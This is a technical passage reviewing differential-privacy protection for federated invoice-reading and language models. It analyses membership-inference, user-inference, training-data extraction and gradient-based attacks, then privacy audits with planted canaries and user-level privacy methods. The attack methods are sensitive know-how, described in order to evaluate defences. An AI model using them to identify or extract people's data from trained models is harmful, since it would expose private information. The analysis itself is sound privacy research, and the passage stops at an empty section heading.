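Under differential privacy, if training behaves like Gaussian noise at ε = 1, no attack can classify more than about 55% of providers correctly on a balanced test. The no-knowledge attack scored 60.5% on the central model at ε = 1. The model's stated budget is sound, because the program sampled providers directly instead of by company. Unless the code has a bug, something other than membership must be raising the attack's score.

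The cap applies to a comparison between a model trained with a provider and a model trained without it, whereas the experiment compares two groups of providers on one model. If the groups differ in any way that affects the model's answers, the attack can exploit that difference, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

A seen provider needs at least two invoices, one for training and one for testing, while an unseen provider needs only one. Large providers are therefore more likely to be in the seen group. Seen providers average 13.7 test questions and unseen ones 11.0, so requiring at least ten questions per provider probably keeps more of the seen ones. An attack that labels most providers "seen" would then score above 50% without any information about them.

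Seen providers may also be easier for any model that has learned to read invoices. Their average scores support this:

| Model | Seen providers (ANLS) | Unseen providers (ANLS) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no invoices | 44.1 | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Central, no privacy | 93.7 | 86.5 | 7.2 |
| Central, ε = 8 | 69.0 | 65.7 | 3.3 |
| Central, ε = 1 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 3.7 |
| Federated, ε = 8 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
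| Federated, ε = 1 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 3.0 |

The difference between seen and unseen providers under privacy is about 3 points and doesn't shrink as ε goes from 8 to 1, although the noise multiplier is about four times as high. That is what one would expect if the difference came from general patterns, such as a layout that many large providers share. The starting model shows almost no difference, and its exact accuracy is slightly higher on unseen providers (37.8% against 37.6%). So the seen providers' invoices become easier only once a model has learned what typical invoices look like.

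This can't explain all of the attack's success. By exact accuracy, the private models do only 2 to 3 points better on seen providers than on unseen ones. With ten questions per provider, chance alone can shift any one provider's measured accuracy by about 15 points either way, so a gap of 2 to 3 points would raise the attack's accuracy from 50% to perhaps 53% on a test with equal numbers of seen and unseen providers. Much of the rest would have to come from the unequal mix of providers, and the attack results don't include the mix at each threshold.

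The remaining possible explanation is chance. Sampling error is about 2 points either way even with all the test providers (about 560 after setting aside the 15%), and it is larger when the test includes only providers with ten or more questions. The margins that Tito and colleagues report, often around 1 point, leave out most of this error because they come from repeating the attack with different random seeds on nearly the same providers.

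Running the no-knowledge attack on the starting model, which has never seen an invoice from this collection, would show how much of the 60% comes from the mix of providers. Training a second model with the two groups swapped would be an even better control, because each provider would be a member in only one run, so membership couldn't explain why a provider is easy in both. Without such a control, the most likely reading is that the attack would score about 60% on this test even if membership had no effect, and that membership adds about 5 points for the central non-private model and almost nothing for the others.

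The way companies are sampled also makes the federated models look safer. Each of the ten rounds draws two of the ten companies, so a given company has about an 11% chance of never being drawn. On average, then, one company in ten contributes nothing to the model, yet its 400 or so providers still count as seen, even though no attack could detect them. This affects the private and non-private federated models alike, so it lowers the attack's scores on both without biasing the comparison between them.

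### How hard the attacks press on the guarantee

An attack can reveal a broken guarantee only if its accuracy exceeds the limit that the guarantee sets. The best provider attack on the unprotected model, at 67%, is too weak for that. The ε and δ inequality alone allows 67% accuracy on a balanced test at an ε of just 0.7. The tighter Gaussian curve allows 67% at an ε of just under 4, and up to 80% at an ε of 8. Even if the noise were never added, this attack would still score within the limit for ε = 8.

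The hidden names are stronger evidence. The non-private model named seen providers about 21 times as often as unseen ones. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the inequality allows that ratio only when ε is at least 3. The true ratio may well be higher, because the two successes on unseen providers could have come from leftover text. At ε = 8 the inequality would allow a ratio of almost 3,000, so the near-total loss of recall under that budget shows much stronger protection than the proof guarantees.

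Overall accuracy is a poor summary of an attack because it can give the same score to an attacker who does slightly better than chance on every provider and one who is certain about a few providers and guesses on the rest. Providers would worry more about the second attacker. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate would distinguish the two, but Tito and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

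The attackers in these tests are also weaker than those the proof covers. They query the finished model and, at most, the public starting model. The proof also covers an attacker who sees the shared model after every round and has the provider's actual training invoices.

Tito and colleagues group providers by the number of test questions, but they don't also break the results down by the number of training invoices, which matters for choosing the privacy unit. In a non-private model, a provider with hundreds of training invoices should be much easier to detect than one with a single invoice. Provider-level clipping should largely remove that difference, and a breakdown by training invoices would show whether it does.

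### Attacks that ask about one document

In a document-level membership attack, the attacker has a particular invoice and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The attacker can ask the model several questions about the invoice and combine the answers, as the provider attack does across a provider's invoices. The signal can come from the image, the recognised text or both.

A model may do unusually well on an invoice it trained on because it learned that page, or just because it learned to recognise the provider. To separate the two, the comparison group should contain other invoices from the same providers. If it contains only invoices from unseen providers, an attack meant to detect individual training documents could succeed by detecting the provider instead.

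In *Extracting Training Data From Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues went beyond testing membership and tried to recover the training data itself. They found that models that answer questions about document images can repeat memorised training answers after the relevant part of the image has been removed. Some of these answers were personal details that occurred only once in the training data. Their experiments also separate memorised answers from those the model could work out by generalising, a distinction that is less clear in the invoice test because of the leftover web address.

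*Reconstructing training data from document understanding models* reports a reconstruction attack that recovers the contents of fields, including invoice amounts of up to six digits. The experiments used two families of document model and two public datasets, one of scanned forms and one of receipts. Adding a membership test raised the attack's accuracy to 22.5%. The attacker can generate many candidate values and keep those that the test marks as training data. A weak membership attack can therefore do more harm as part of a larger attack than its own accuracy suggests.

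Each attack bears on a different guarantee:

| Attack | What the attacker holds | Guarantee it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Provider membership | Other invoices from the provider | User-level |
| Hidden name or e-mail address | Other invoices from the provider, with the detail removed | User-level |
| Asking for missing tax numbers | Any invoices | User-level, if the number is on several invoices |
| Document membership | The invoice in question | Document-level |
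| Recovering a detail that occurs once | A page with the detail removed | Document-level |

A model can leak which providers were in its training data even when a document-level attack fails. An attacker may be unable to tell whether the model trained on a supplier's March invoice or its April one, yet still infer from any new invoice from that supplier that the supplier was in the training data, because all of the supplier's training invoices changed the model in similar ways.

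### The contest models

Tobaben and colleagues ran no membership attacks, gradient inversion or audits on the entries to the invoice contest. Several organisers checked the privacy claims by separately reading each team's description, privacy proof and source code, concentrating on clipping, noise and accounting. Most proofs followed the baseline's, so they were quick to check.

This is a reasonable way to check a handful of entries, but it examines the code without running it. Tobaben and colleagues warn that small mistakes in clipping, sampling or scaling the noise can weaken a guarantee or void it. An audit, which attacks a model to estimate its actual privacy loss, can catch some of these mistakes but can't prove that a model is private. They consider audits a useful addition to proofs and code review, and note that recent methods require much less computation.

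An attack on the contest models would also be more informative than another attack on the earlier ones, because the winner trained far fewer values over six times as many rounds, and nobody can tell from ε alone whether that makes hidden names easier or harder to recover. Tobaben and colleagues announced a red-team challenge for the SaTML 2025 conference, in which teams would run privacy attacks on models from the contest.

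## Testing models whose protection covers only single documents

Neither invoice project protected single documents, so the closest test uses emails, with senders corresponding to providers. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a family of small public language models, and tried to tell whose text was in the training data. They then repeated the attack on models trained with protection for each email separately.

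### Recognising an owner from other text

The attacker holds some text by the target but none that the model trained on, just as the provider attacker holds other invoices. They can query the model for the probability it gives to a text. They also need a reference model that never trained on the target's data, usually the public model from which the fine-tuning started. The attack has three steps:

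1. For each text, the attacker takes the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model and subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the reference model.
2. They average these differences over all $m$ texts.
3. If the average is above a threshold, they conclude that the target's data was in the training set.

$$\hat T=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

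The reference model is needed because some text is easy for any model to predict. "Thanks, see you on Monday" is probable whether or not its writer was in the training data, so only the change in its probability since the start of fine-tuning is informative.

This is a likelihood-ratio test. When the choice is between two known sources of text, no other test detects more at the same false positive rate. Here, the attacker must choose between all the models that trained on this person's text and all those that did not, so the test isn't guaranteed to be the best attack. A stronger attack would be to train many models with and without the target's text and compare them, but Kandpal and colleagues rule that out because it would take too much computation for language models.

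A small calculation shows which owners the score picks out. Suppose the fine-tuned model has learned the training data perfectly, the target wrote a share $\alpha$ of it, and the reference model has learned everyone else's text. If a text is $r$ times as probable from the target as from the others, the ratio inside the logarithm is $1+\alpha(r-1)$. Take $r$ = 1,000. With 68 owners who contributed equally, the ratio is about 15.7 and its logarithm 2.8. With 2,597 owners, the ratio is about 1.4 and its logarithm 0.33. If the target writes like everyone else, $r$ is 1 and the score is zero whatever the share. Kandpal and colleagues prove a general version:

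$$\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u})\;<\;\bar T\;\le\;\alpha\,\chi^2(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u}).$$

Here $\bar T$ is the target's average score over unlimited text, $D_u$ is the distribution of the target's text, and $D_{-u}$ is the distribution of everyone else's. KL and $\chi^2$ are standard measures of how far apart two distributions are. Owners with a lot of data or distinctive data are therefore the easiest to detect.

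The experiments support this. Kandpal and colleagues trained on data from half of the owners in each collection and kept the other half for comparison. They measured the attack by its AUROC, the chance that a random owner whose data was used in training scores higher than a random owner whose data was not, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Collection | Owner | Owners | Median documents per owner | Attack AUROC |
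|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | sender | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| News articles | website | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | username | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

On the Enron collection, which has few owners and whose emails are full of names and signatures, the attack needed only one fresh email per sender to reach an AUROC of 73%. A model ten times larger was no easier to attack on the news data (65.3% against 65.8%). GPT-Neo's original training data overlapped with these collections, including text from the owners treated as unseen, so the figures probably understate the risk.

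### Emails protected one at a time

For the document-level test, Kandpal and colleagues clipped each email's gradient and added noise, with δ = 0.000001. "Error" below is the model's prediction error on held-out text.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack AUROC | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
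| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Error | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

Protecting single emails removed more than half of the attack's advantage over guessing. With 68 seen and 68 unseen senders, an AUROC near 65% has a sampling error of about 9 points either way, so the results don't distinguish the three private models from one another, but the attack still did better than chance on all three.

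The formal guarantee can't explain the improvement. The median sender had about 226 emails in the training data. If the training behaves like Gaussian noise, ε = 2 corresponds to a μ of about 0.45 for one email and about 100 for 226 emails. Dong and colleagues regard even a μ of 6 as almost no protection.

The private models may have leaked less partly because they learned less. The non-private model had a lower error than the ε = 32 model after a third of one pass over the data. The experiment didn't include the right control, a non-private model stopped at that point. On the news data, an attack on a model stopped after about half a pass had an AUROC of about 62% instead of 66%, and kept four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. So brief training doesn't necessarily hide owners, and the noise probably accounts for some of the reduced leakage on the emails.

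The row for 1% false positives is based on too few senders to support much. The attack seems to get better under privacy in this row, which Kandpal and colleagues take as a sign that document-level privacy can fail to protect users. With 68 unseen senders, a single false alarm is already a rate of 1.5%, so a 1% limit allows none. The row therefore counts the seen senders who scored above the highest-scoring unseen sender: three without privacy, six at both ε = 2 and ε = 8, and seven at ε = 32. Replacing that one unseen sender with another could change every number in the row.

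The 5% row, which allows three false alarms, is slightly more reliable. In that row, the attack found 19 senders without privacy and seven or eight with it. The experiment suggests that document-level privacy made senders considerably harder to detect on average but left some detectable. The results give no reliable information about the most exposed senders.

Kandpal and colleagues did not test user-level privacy on the emails because they thought there were far too few senders for it. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two guarantees would protect senders better at the same accuracy.

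### Clipping, duplicates and caps

The same study tried less demanding defences. To make the test harder, the researchers planted 180 users in the news and Reddit data, each made by taking a real user and inserting the same short passage into all of that user's documents. A real example of such a passage is a supplier's tax number, which appears on every invoice it sends. Inserting five tokens raised the AUROC on the news data from 63% to 69%, and inserting ten raised it on Reddit from 56% to 65%.

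Clipping without noise had no effect, whether the researchers clipped each document's gradient or the whole batch's. The planted users' gradients were not larger than anyone else's, so clipping shrank them all alike.

About 11% of the news articles were exact copies of others from the same website, mostly because of scraping errors, and removing them lowered the attack's AUROC from 65.7% to 59.1%. The emails and Reddit comments had no exact duplicates, but the attack still worked on them.

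Capping the number of documents per owner reduced the attack's success the most. In the news data, its success against planted users with a ten-token passage fell from 77% at 100 documents each to almost chance at five. The average invoice provider has six documents, so it might be hard to detect by this method, unlike the provider with 2,283. Because a cap discards data, Kandpal and colleagues recommend it only where there are many users and plenty of data. Keeping five emails from each of the 68 training senders would leave 340 of about 41,000.

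### Writers spread over sixteen clients

The email models were trained in one place, but *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test in a federation, using images of handwritten digits and letters. The researchers spread the images of 1,750 writers across 16 clients and left out another 1,750 writers. Each writer had about 140 images, half for training and half for the attacker, so each client trained on four or five images from a typical writer, as if each supplier had invoiced all the companies.

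One attack counts the writer's images on which the final model's error is below a threshold. The other needs the shared model from every round, which any client has, and counts the rounds in which the error on the writer's images fell. The two attacks did about equally well. The attacker sets the threshold using writers already known to be in or out of the training data. The attack worked with a hundred such writers and with five, but with only one it was close to guessing.

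Suri and colleagues then trained with three privacy units, which they call "item", "subject" and "user", at the same budget of ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. By "user" they mean a whole client.

| Protected unit | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91.9% |
| One image (document-level) | 73% | 85.1% |
| One writer (user-level) | 65% | 81.5% |
| One client (client-level) | 51% | 41.0% |

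This is the most direct comparison of the privacy units on the same data. Protecting writers instead of images lowered the attack's success by 8 points and the model's accuracy by 3.6 points. The accuracy gap widens as the privacy budget shrinks. At ε = 0.5, the model scored 68.9% with images protected and 57.4% with writers protected. Protecting whole clients stopped the attack, but only by making the model too inaccurate to be useful.

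The attack on the image-level model also shows that protecting each image with ε = 4 does not give its writer the same protection. If the noise behaves like a Gaussian, a guarantee of ε = 4 caps an attacker's accuracy at about 68%, and this attack reached 73%. The result does not violate the guarantee, because the guarantee covered one image and each writer had about 70 in training.

Suri and colleagues describe the writer-level result as near random, which understates the attack. Its accuracy of 65% is well above chance and just under the Gaussian cap of 68%. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the attack's 0.72 is close to the 0.67 that an attacker would get on a balanced test by always answering "in".

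The attack did no better than guessing on a dataset whose owners were 660 characters from Shakespeare's plays, where the model predicted the next letter of their lines. Even without differential privacy, the attack's accuracy was only 50% to 51%, because the characters use the alphabet in much the same way. In half of 720 simulated federations, the attacks were also no better than guessing, but they reached F1 scores of about 0.95 in the most exposed ones. The most exposed federations had high-dimensional data, larger models, at least 20 rounds of training, and owners whose data repeated the same values. Suri and colleagues compare such owners to shoppers who buy the same things again. Suppliers who print the same details on every invoice are another example.

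### Attacks on federated models in 2026

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST ran an exercise in which teams attacked models trained on plant genomes. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that placed first against the unprotected and weakly protected models. The privacy unit was one record, which held the 125,767 gene variants of one soybean plant. This is the easiest case for document-level protection, because no owner has a second record that could add to the leak.

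Four clients trained models to predict seed colour. The attacker played the server, could query each client's own model, and colluded with one of the clients. For each of 73 test records, the attacker had to name the client that trained on it or answer that none did. Random assignment is right about 26% of the time. The winning attack, which combined seven weaker ones, was right 53% of the time without differential privacy, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10.

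The results for the colluding client's 116 records, 13 of which were training members, depended heavily on the attack. With at most one false alarm, a simple attack based on the model's error found 12 of the 13 without privacy and none at ε = 200. The combined attack still found four at ε = 200, so a tester who had only the simple attack would have judged that model safe when it was not. At ε = 10 neither attack found any, but the models had learned little. In de Carvalho Bertoli's simulation of the full federation, models at ε = 10 got between 16% and 47% of colours right, compared with about 93% without privacy and 25% for guessing among the four colours.

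A server that sees each client's update can detect training texts far better than one that only queries models. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a property of linear layers, which federations usually fine-tune. The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of terms, one for each input vector, and each term is a multiple of that input. So if a text was in the batch, its internal vector lies in the space that the gradient spans. The server runs a candidate text through the model, projects its vector onto that space and measures the remainder. A remainder near zero indicates that the text was in the batch.

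With 30 clients and batches of 16 texts, an attack using one round's gradient reached an AUROC of 1.00 on two collections of short texts, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. On a collection of restaurant tips and one of longer film reviews, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.94. The attack tests for one exact text, and a person may have written several. When each client protects its documents before sending an update, the noise must withstand this attack.

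Deng and colleagues describe the attack in their abstract as effective even under strong differential privacy, but their measurements contradict this. They report the noise level σ, with a clipping bound of 1, but no ε. At σ = 0.01 and batches of 16, the attack's AUROC was 0.86 and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. At σ = 0.1 and above, the AUROC was about 0.51 to 0.52, and accuracy was between 51% and 56% on a yes-or-no task. If σ is the noise multiplier, one release at σ = 0.01 has a μ of 100, which gives effectively no privacy. At σ = 0.1, where the attack had already failed, μ is 10, which is still far too high for a useful guarantee. The noise that stopped the attack also left this model with little accuracy. Deng and colleagues leave out secure aggregation, whose overhead they consider too high for federated language models.

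### What a successful attack proves

The inequality that limits an attacker can also run backwards, as it did for the hidden names on the invoices. If an attack has a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR, then any ε that the training satisfies must obey

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}},$$

and the same holds with the roles of "in" and "out" swapped. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 models with a certain user and 1,000 without. The attack answers "in" for 200 of the first group and 20 of the second. The ratio is 10, which points to an ε of at least 2.3. Chance could have helped, so the tester replaces both rates with cautious 95% confidence limits, which lowers the bound to about 1.7. If the designer had claimed ε = 1 for that user, the claim would be false, and the likely culprit would be a bug or a mistake in the proof.

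The Enron results support much weaker lower bounds on ε than their AUROC suggests. Without differential privacy, the attack found 39 of the 68 seen senders at a false positive rate of at most 10% on the 68 unseen ones. Treating the senders as repeated trials gives a lower bound of about 0.9, although the model's true ε is infinite. At ε = 32, the attack found seven senders without a false alarm, which supports no lower bound above zero.

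A failed attack proves nothing about ε, because a better one may succeed. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that attacks give only a lower bound on ε because finding its true value requires the worst possible dataset, the worst record to add to it and the most revealing set of outcomes, and a search will not always find them.

Attacks are also improving. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) describe an attack that uses only the words a model predicts wrongly and checks whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct words. It takes two passes through a model per text and requires no training. They conclude that fine-tuned models leak substantially more than earlier attacks had indicated.

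### Audits with planted users

Tests on real owners can mislead, because the seen and unseen groups may differ for reasons unrelated to training, as they probably did in the invoice test. Auditors therefore plant invented records, called canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the auditor adds a random subset of the canaries to the training data, then tries to tell which ones were added. Random choice makes the two groups alike, and invented records put no real person's privacy at risk. Boglioni and colleagues also searched for canaries that are easier to detect, and found that those they had tuned on a small non-private model still worked against larger private ones.

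To audit a user-level guarantee, the auditor has to plant whole users. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, do this during a single run of federated averaging. Each planted client sends an update in a random direction. In a model with a million parameters, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.001. If the final model aligns noticeably with the planted updates, it has retained them, and the degree of alignment gives an estimate of ε. The estimate was high when the attacker saw every intermediate model and the noise was low, and far lower when the attacker saw only the final model. Because the planted unit is a client, this directly tests protection for a phone's owner, but not for a provider whose invoices are mixed with those of 400 others.

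*CANIFE* (2022) designs a record whose effect on the model differs as much as possible from that of real clients, and measures privacy loss at intervals during training. On tweets, with a stated ε of 50, the measured loss stayed well below the theoretical loss. But Andrew and colleagues point out that the method assumes an auditor with extensive access, including to every intermediate model.

The most recent user-level audit tests Private Evolution, a method that trains no model on private data. A server proposes synthetic texts, each user's device votes for those closest to its own records, and the server publishes the vote counts with noise. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) planted users with 64 records each and replaced about 1% of the 8,192 proposed texts with probes that the planted users would vote for. The proved guarantee for a whole user was ε = 1.695. The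 table gives the highest lower bound the audit established among five planted users.

| Planted user | Probes | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | None | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user | Paraphrases chosen to stand out | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Invented user with random strings | Matching random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

Users with natural text realised at most 40% of the permitted privacy loss, while invented users realised about two-thirds, so an attacker could realise most of the budget. This illustrates why audits use unusual records, since a test with only ordinary users would have made the system look much safer than the proof guarantees.

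Aketi and colleagues could repeat each test a million times because publishing a vote count takes little compute. Training a model takes too much to repeat that often. An auditor could instead count an attack's errors in a single training run, but this would need an impractical number of planted users. Suppose the auditor plants 100 invented providers, holds back another 100 and classifies every one correctly. The 95% confidence limits would still allow a false positive rate of 3.6%, so the result would show only that ε is at least about 3.3. To show that ε exceeds 8, the auditor would need about 11,000 planted providers and as many held back, but the collection has only 4,149 real ones.

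Auditors can get around this by assuming that the attack scores follow two bell curves and estimating the distance between them, which is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 planted texts and 3,000 held-back texts, which is enough to measure a μ of up to about 7. An ε of 8 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of only 1.67. However, the result is an estimate and no longer proves that a claim is false.

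Their canaries suit the invoice problem well. A public language model writes them in the style of the private data, with a setting that makes its choices unusually random, so the texts are plausible but rare. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on the Enron emails with these canaries mixed in. Because the canaries are invented, an auditor can insert the same one many times to measure how exposed a secret becomes when several records share it, without endangering a real person.

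Document-level protection needs this experiment, but Mitchell and colleagues' main results are for models without differential privacy. Kandpal and colleagues planted users with a shared passage, but ran their document-level privacy test only on the real senders. An auditor could combine the two approaches by planting invented suppliers with one, six or a hundred invoices each, repeating the same made-up tax number across a supplier's invoices, and training with a document-level ε of 1. Group privacy gives the worst-case leakage for each number of invoices, and the audit would show how close an attack comes to it.

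## When the data owner is not the same as the client

The provider-level guarantees so far depend on each provider's invoices being held by only one of the ten companies, as they are in the invoice dataset. Real suppliers usually have more than one customer, and a courier or law firm could easily invoice all ten.

### Owners spread over several clients

A person who types on a phone and a tablet counts as two clients in a federation of devices. A patient who goes to three hospitals has records at three clients, each of which also holds records from thousands of other patients. In both cases, training can satisfy its stated ε for the unit it protects but give the person a weaker guarantee.

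Client-level protection weakens as more clients hold the same owner's data. If each hospital's whole contribution is protected with an ε of 1, then by group privacy the guarantee for a patient with records at three hospitals has an ε of 3 and a δ about 11 times as large.

The provider-level algorithm fails in a different way, because each company acts as if it held all of a provider's invoices, and the noise is only large enough to hide a shift of $C$. If two companies in the same round have invoices from the same courier, that courier can shift the total by $2C$. The courier's invoices are also used in more rounds than the privacy budget allows for.

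The strictest invoice model has a stated ε of 1, with a noise multiplier of 2.85 and ten rounds. Suppose that two companies join each round, that each company joins twice, and that an observer knows which ones joined. The Gaussian formula then gives:

| Companies the supplier invoices | Largest shift in one round | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $C$ | 2.0 |
| 3, never in the same round | $C$ | 3.7 |
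| 10 | $2C$ | 11.4 |

(The figure for one company is lower than the earlier 2.8 because the earlier figure also allows for runs in which a company joins more often than average.) Nobody in the federation would notice the problem, because each company sees only its own invoices and secure aggregation hides the separate updates from the server.

### Dividing one clipping bound between institutions

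*ULDP-FL* presents a method for this case. It assumes that the institutions have already matched their records, so that an owner has the same identifier everywhere, and that all of them take part in every round. A round goes like this:

1. Each institution starts from the shared model and trains it separately for each owner, on that owner's records alone.
2. It clips each owner's change to length $C$, as the provider-level algorithm does.
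3. It multiplies the clipped change by a weight. For any one owner, the weights at all the institutions add up to 1.
4. It sums the weighted changes over its owners and adds noise with variance $\sigma^2C^2/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of institutions.
5. The server adds up the institutions' totals by secure aggregation and updates the model.

If an owner's weights $w_s$ across institutions sum to 1, the owner can shift the sum by at most $\sum_s w_sC = C$, however many institutions hold their records. The noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so the usual accounting applies. With a noise multiplier of $\sigma = 5$ and δ = 0.00001, ε is 2.8 after ten rounds and 10.7 after a hundred.

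The server can lower ε by drawing a random sample of owners each round and setting the other owners' weights to zero. This avoids the flaw in the invoice method's random draw of companies, because the server draws each owner independently and every institution is present in every round. The server knows which owners it drew, so the lower ε doesn't hold against the server.

The simplest weight is $1/|S|$ for everyone. Companies then don't need to match their suppliers, because each of the ten multiplies every clipped change by a tenth. But a supplier with only one customer contributes at most $C/10$, while the noise stays the same. Weights proportional to the number of records fix this. A supplier with three, two and one invoices at three companies gets weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

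### Computing the weights in private

Proportional weights require each supplier's total number of invoices, and no company should have to reveal its share of that total. *ULDP-FL* combines several cryptographic tools to get round this. For the supplier with three, two and one invoices, the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The companies agree on a secret random number for the supplier, say 7, which the server doesn't know.
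2. Each company multiplies its count by 7, which gives 21, 14 and 7. It hides the result behind random masks that cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total, 42.
3. The server computes 1/42, encrypts it and sends it to the companies. It has to encrypt the number because the companies know the 7 and could work out the supplier's total.
4. The encryption lets a company multiply the hidden number by an ordinary one without decrypting it. The first company multiplies it by 3 × 7 and by its clipped change. This leaves exactly half the change, still encrypted.
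5. The companies add their noise and masks, and the server decrypts only the grand total.

The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a very large number, so no one can infer anything about the 6 from a figure like 42.

The protocol is slow, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of model parameters and the number of owners. The two medical benchmarks in the timing tests used models with fewer than 100 parameters, and *ULDP-FL* leaves models with millions of parameters to future work. The invoice model has 250 million. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator can't read, might replace the encryption.

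Matching invoice records across companies is a further difficulty. To apply the weights, a company needs a common list of suppliers, and from that list it learns which suppliers the rest of the federation uses, though not which company uses which. This is close to what the provider guarantee is supposed to hide. Replacing names with codes helps little if a company can compute the code from a tax number it already has. The companies therefore need a private matching method, or they must accept equal weights.

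### How it compares with simpler methods

*ULDP-FL* measures its method, ULDP-AVG, against two baselines.

| Method | What it clips | How it covers an owner at several institutions |
|---|---|---|
| ULDP-NAIVE | Each institution's whole update | Adds enough noise to hide a change in every institution's update at once |
| ULDP-GROUP | Each record, with at most *k* records per owner | Applies group privacy for *k* records |
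| ULDP-AVG | Each owner's update at each institution | Weights the updates so that they share one bound |

The naive method suffers from having so few updates to average. With ten companies and 4,149 providers, its noise is 4,149 times as large as ULDP-AVG's, relative to the longest total that each method's clipping allows. (The real gap is smaller, because providers' updates point in different directions and partly cancel.)

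The group method's privacy guarantee weakens sharply when it is converted from one record to a group of records. In one calculation with a noise multiplier of 5, a sampling rate of 0.01 and 100,000 steps, ε rose from 2.85 for one record to 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64.

The experiments used credit-card transactions and handwritten digits, with five institutions each, and two small medical datasets, with four and six. All used a noise multiplier of 5. ULDP-AVG came close to the best methods in accuracy while using a far smaller ε than the group method. The naive method also had a small ε, but its models were much less accurate. ULDP-AVG was still less accurate than non-private training, and proportional weights narrowed the gap most when owners' records were unevenly spread over many institutions.

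Two results relevant to the invoices are less favourable to ULDP-AVG. First, when owners had few records each, the group method was sometimes more accurate, and with a cap of two records on the digit data it also reached a reasonably small ε. The average provider has only six invoices, so the group method would be worth trying, although a cap of two would keep at most 8,298 of the 24,900 invoices. Second, ULDP-AVG learned slowly from 100 owners who had each written at most two different digits, because training on one such owner at a time pulls the model in a narrow direction. The problem was much smaller with 10,000 owners. Each provider's invoices are similarly one-sided, but there are thousands of providers.

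### Subject-level protection

Marathe and Kanani (2021), at Oracle, gave the same goal a different name, subject-level privacy. In *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, they call the person whose information is in the records a "subject" and use "user" only for a client. Training is subject-level private if the usual differential privacy inequality holds for any two sets of subjects that differ in one subject, no matter which clients hold their data.

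Clients don't appear in the definition, so it covers a subject the same way whether their data is at one client or ten. It is user-level privacy in the sense used here, and it makes explicit that a subject's data may be spread over several clients.

Marathe and Kanani explain why document-level and client-level privacy can both fall short, using the example of a shopper who buys from several online stores that train a model together. Document-level privacy hides each order but can leak the shopper's overall buying pattern. Client-level privacy hides each store's contribution, but the combined updates from several stores can still reveal that pattern. In the extreme case, all the data held by several clients comes from one person.

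A longer paper of the same title, by Marathe, Kanani and colleagues (2022), has two main algorithms. Each client runs them locally, on random batches of documents:

- **LocalGroupDP** clips each document's gradient and counts how many documents the most frequent subject has in the batch. If the count is three, it adds enough noise for a third of the budget, so that group privacy brings the guarantee for that subject back up to the full ε.
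- **HiGradAvgDP** clips each document's gradient, averages the clipped gradients of each subject, and adds noise for one subject's average. No subject can shift the sum by more than $C$, so the noise doesn't have to grow with the count.

HiGradAvgDP is better in theory but did worse in the tests because it builds its batches by sampling documents. A subject with a hundred documents is therefore about a hundred times as likely to be in a batch as a subject with one. The noise has to be large enough to protect the most frequent subject, which raised it roughly tenfold on one dataset and by another factor of ten on the other. The provider-level algorithm avoids this by sampling owners instead.

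The tests used the same handwriting and Shakespeare data as the subject membership attacks by Suri and colleagues. Each subject's data was spread evenly over 16 clients, and the stated privacy parameters were ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Each writer had 145 images on average, and each character had 4,484 text samples.

| Comparison of test accuracy | Handwriting | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level against no privacy | 8% lower | 22% lower |
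| LocalGroupDP against document-level | 15% lower | 18% lower |
| HiGradAvgDP against document-level | 22% lower | Far lower |

LocalGroupDP also lost accuracy when the subjects' data was less evenly spread. Its accuracy on handwriting fell below 50% as the average size of the largest group in a batch grew from three documents to six.

Another weakness of LocalGroupDP is that its noise level depends on which subjects are in the batch, while the proof of group privacy assumes the same noise with and without the subject. An observer can estimate the noise level quite precisely in a model with many parameters, so a jump in the noise could reveal that the batch included a subject with many documents. A fixed cap on documents per subject would remove this leak.

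### Why each client's guarantee is not enough

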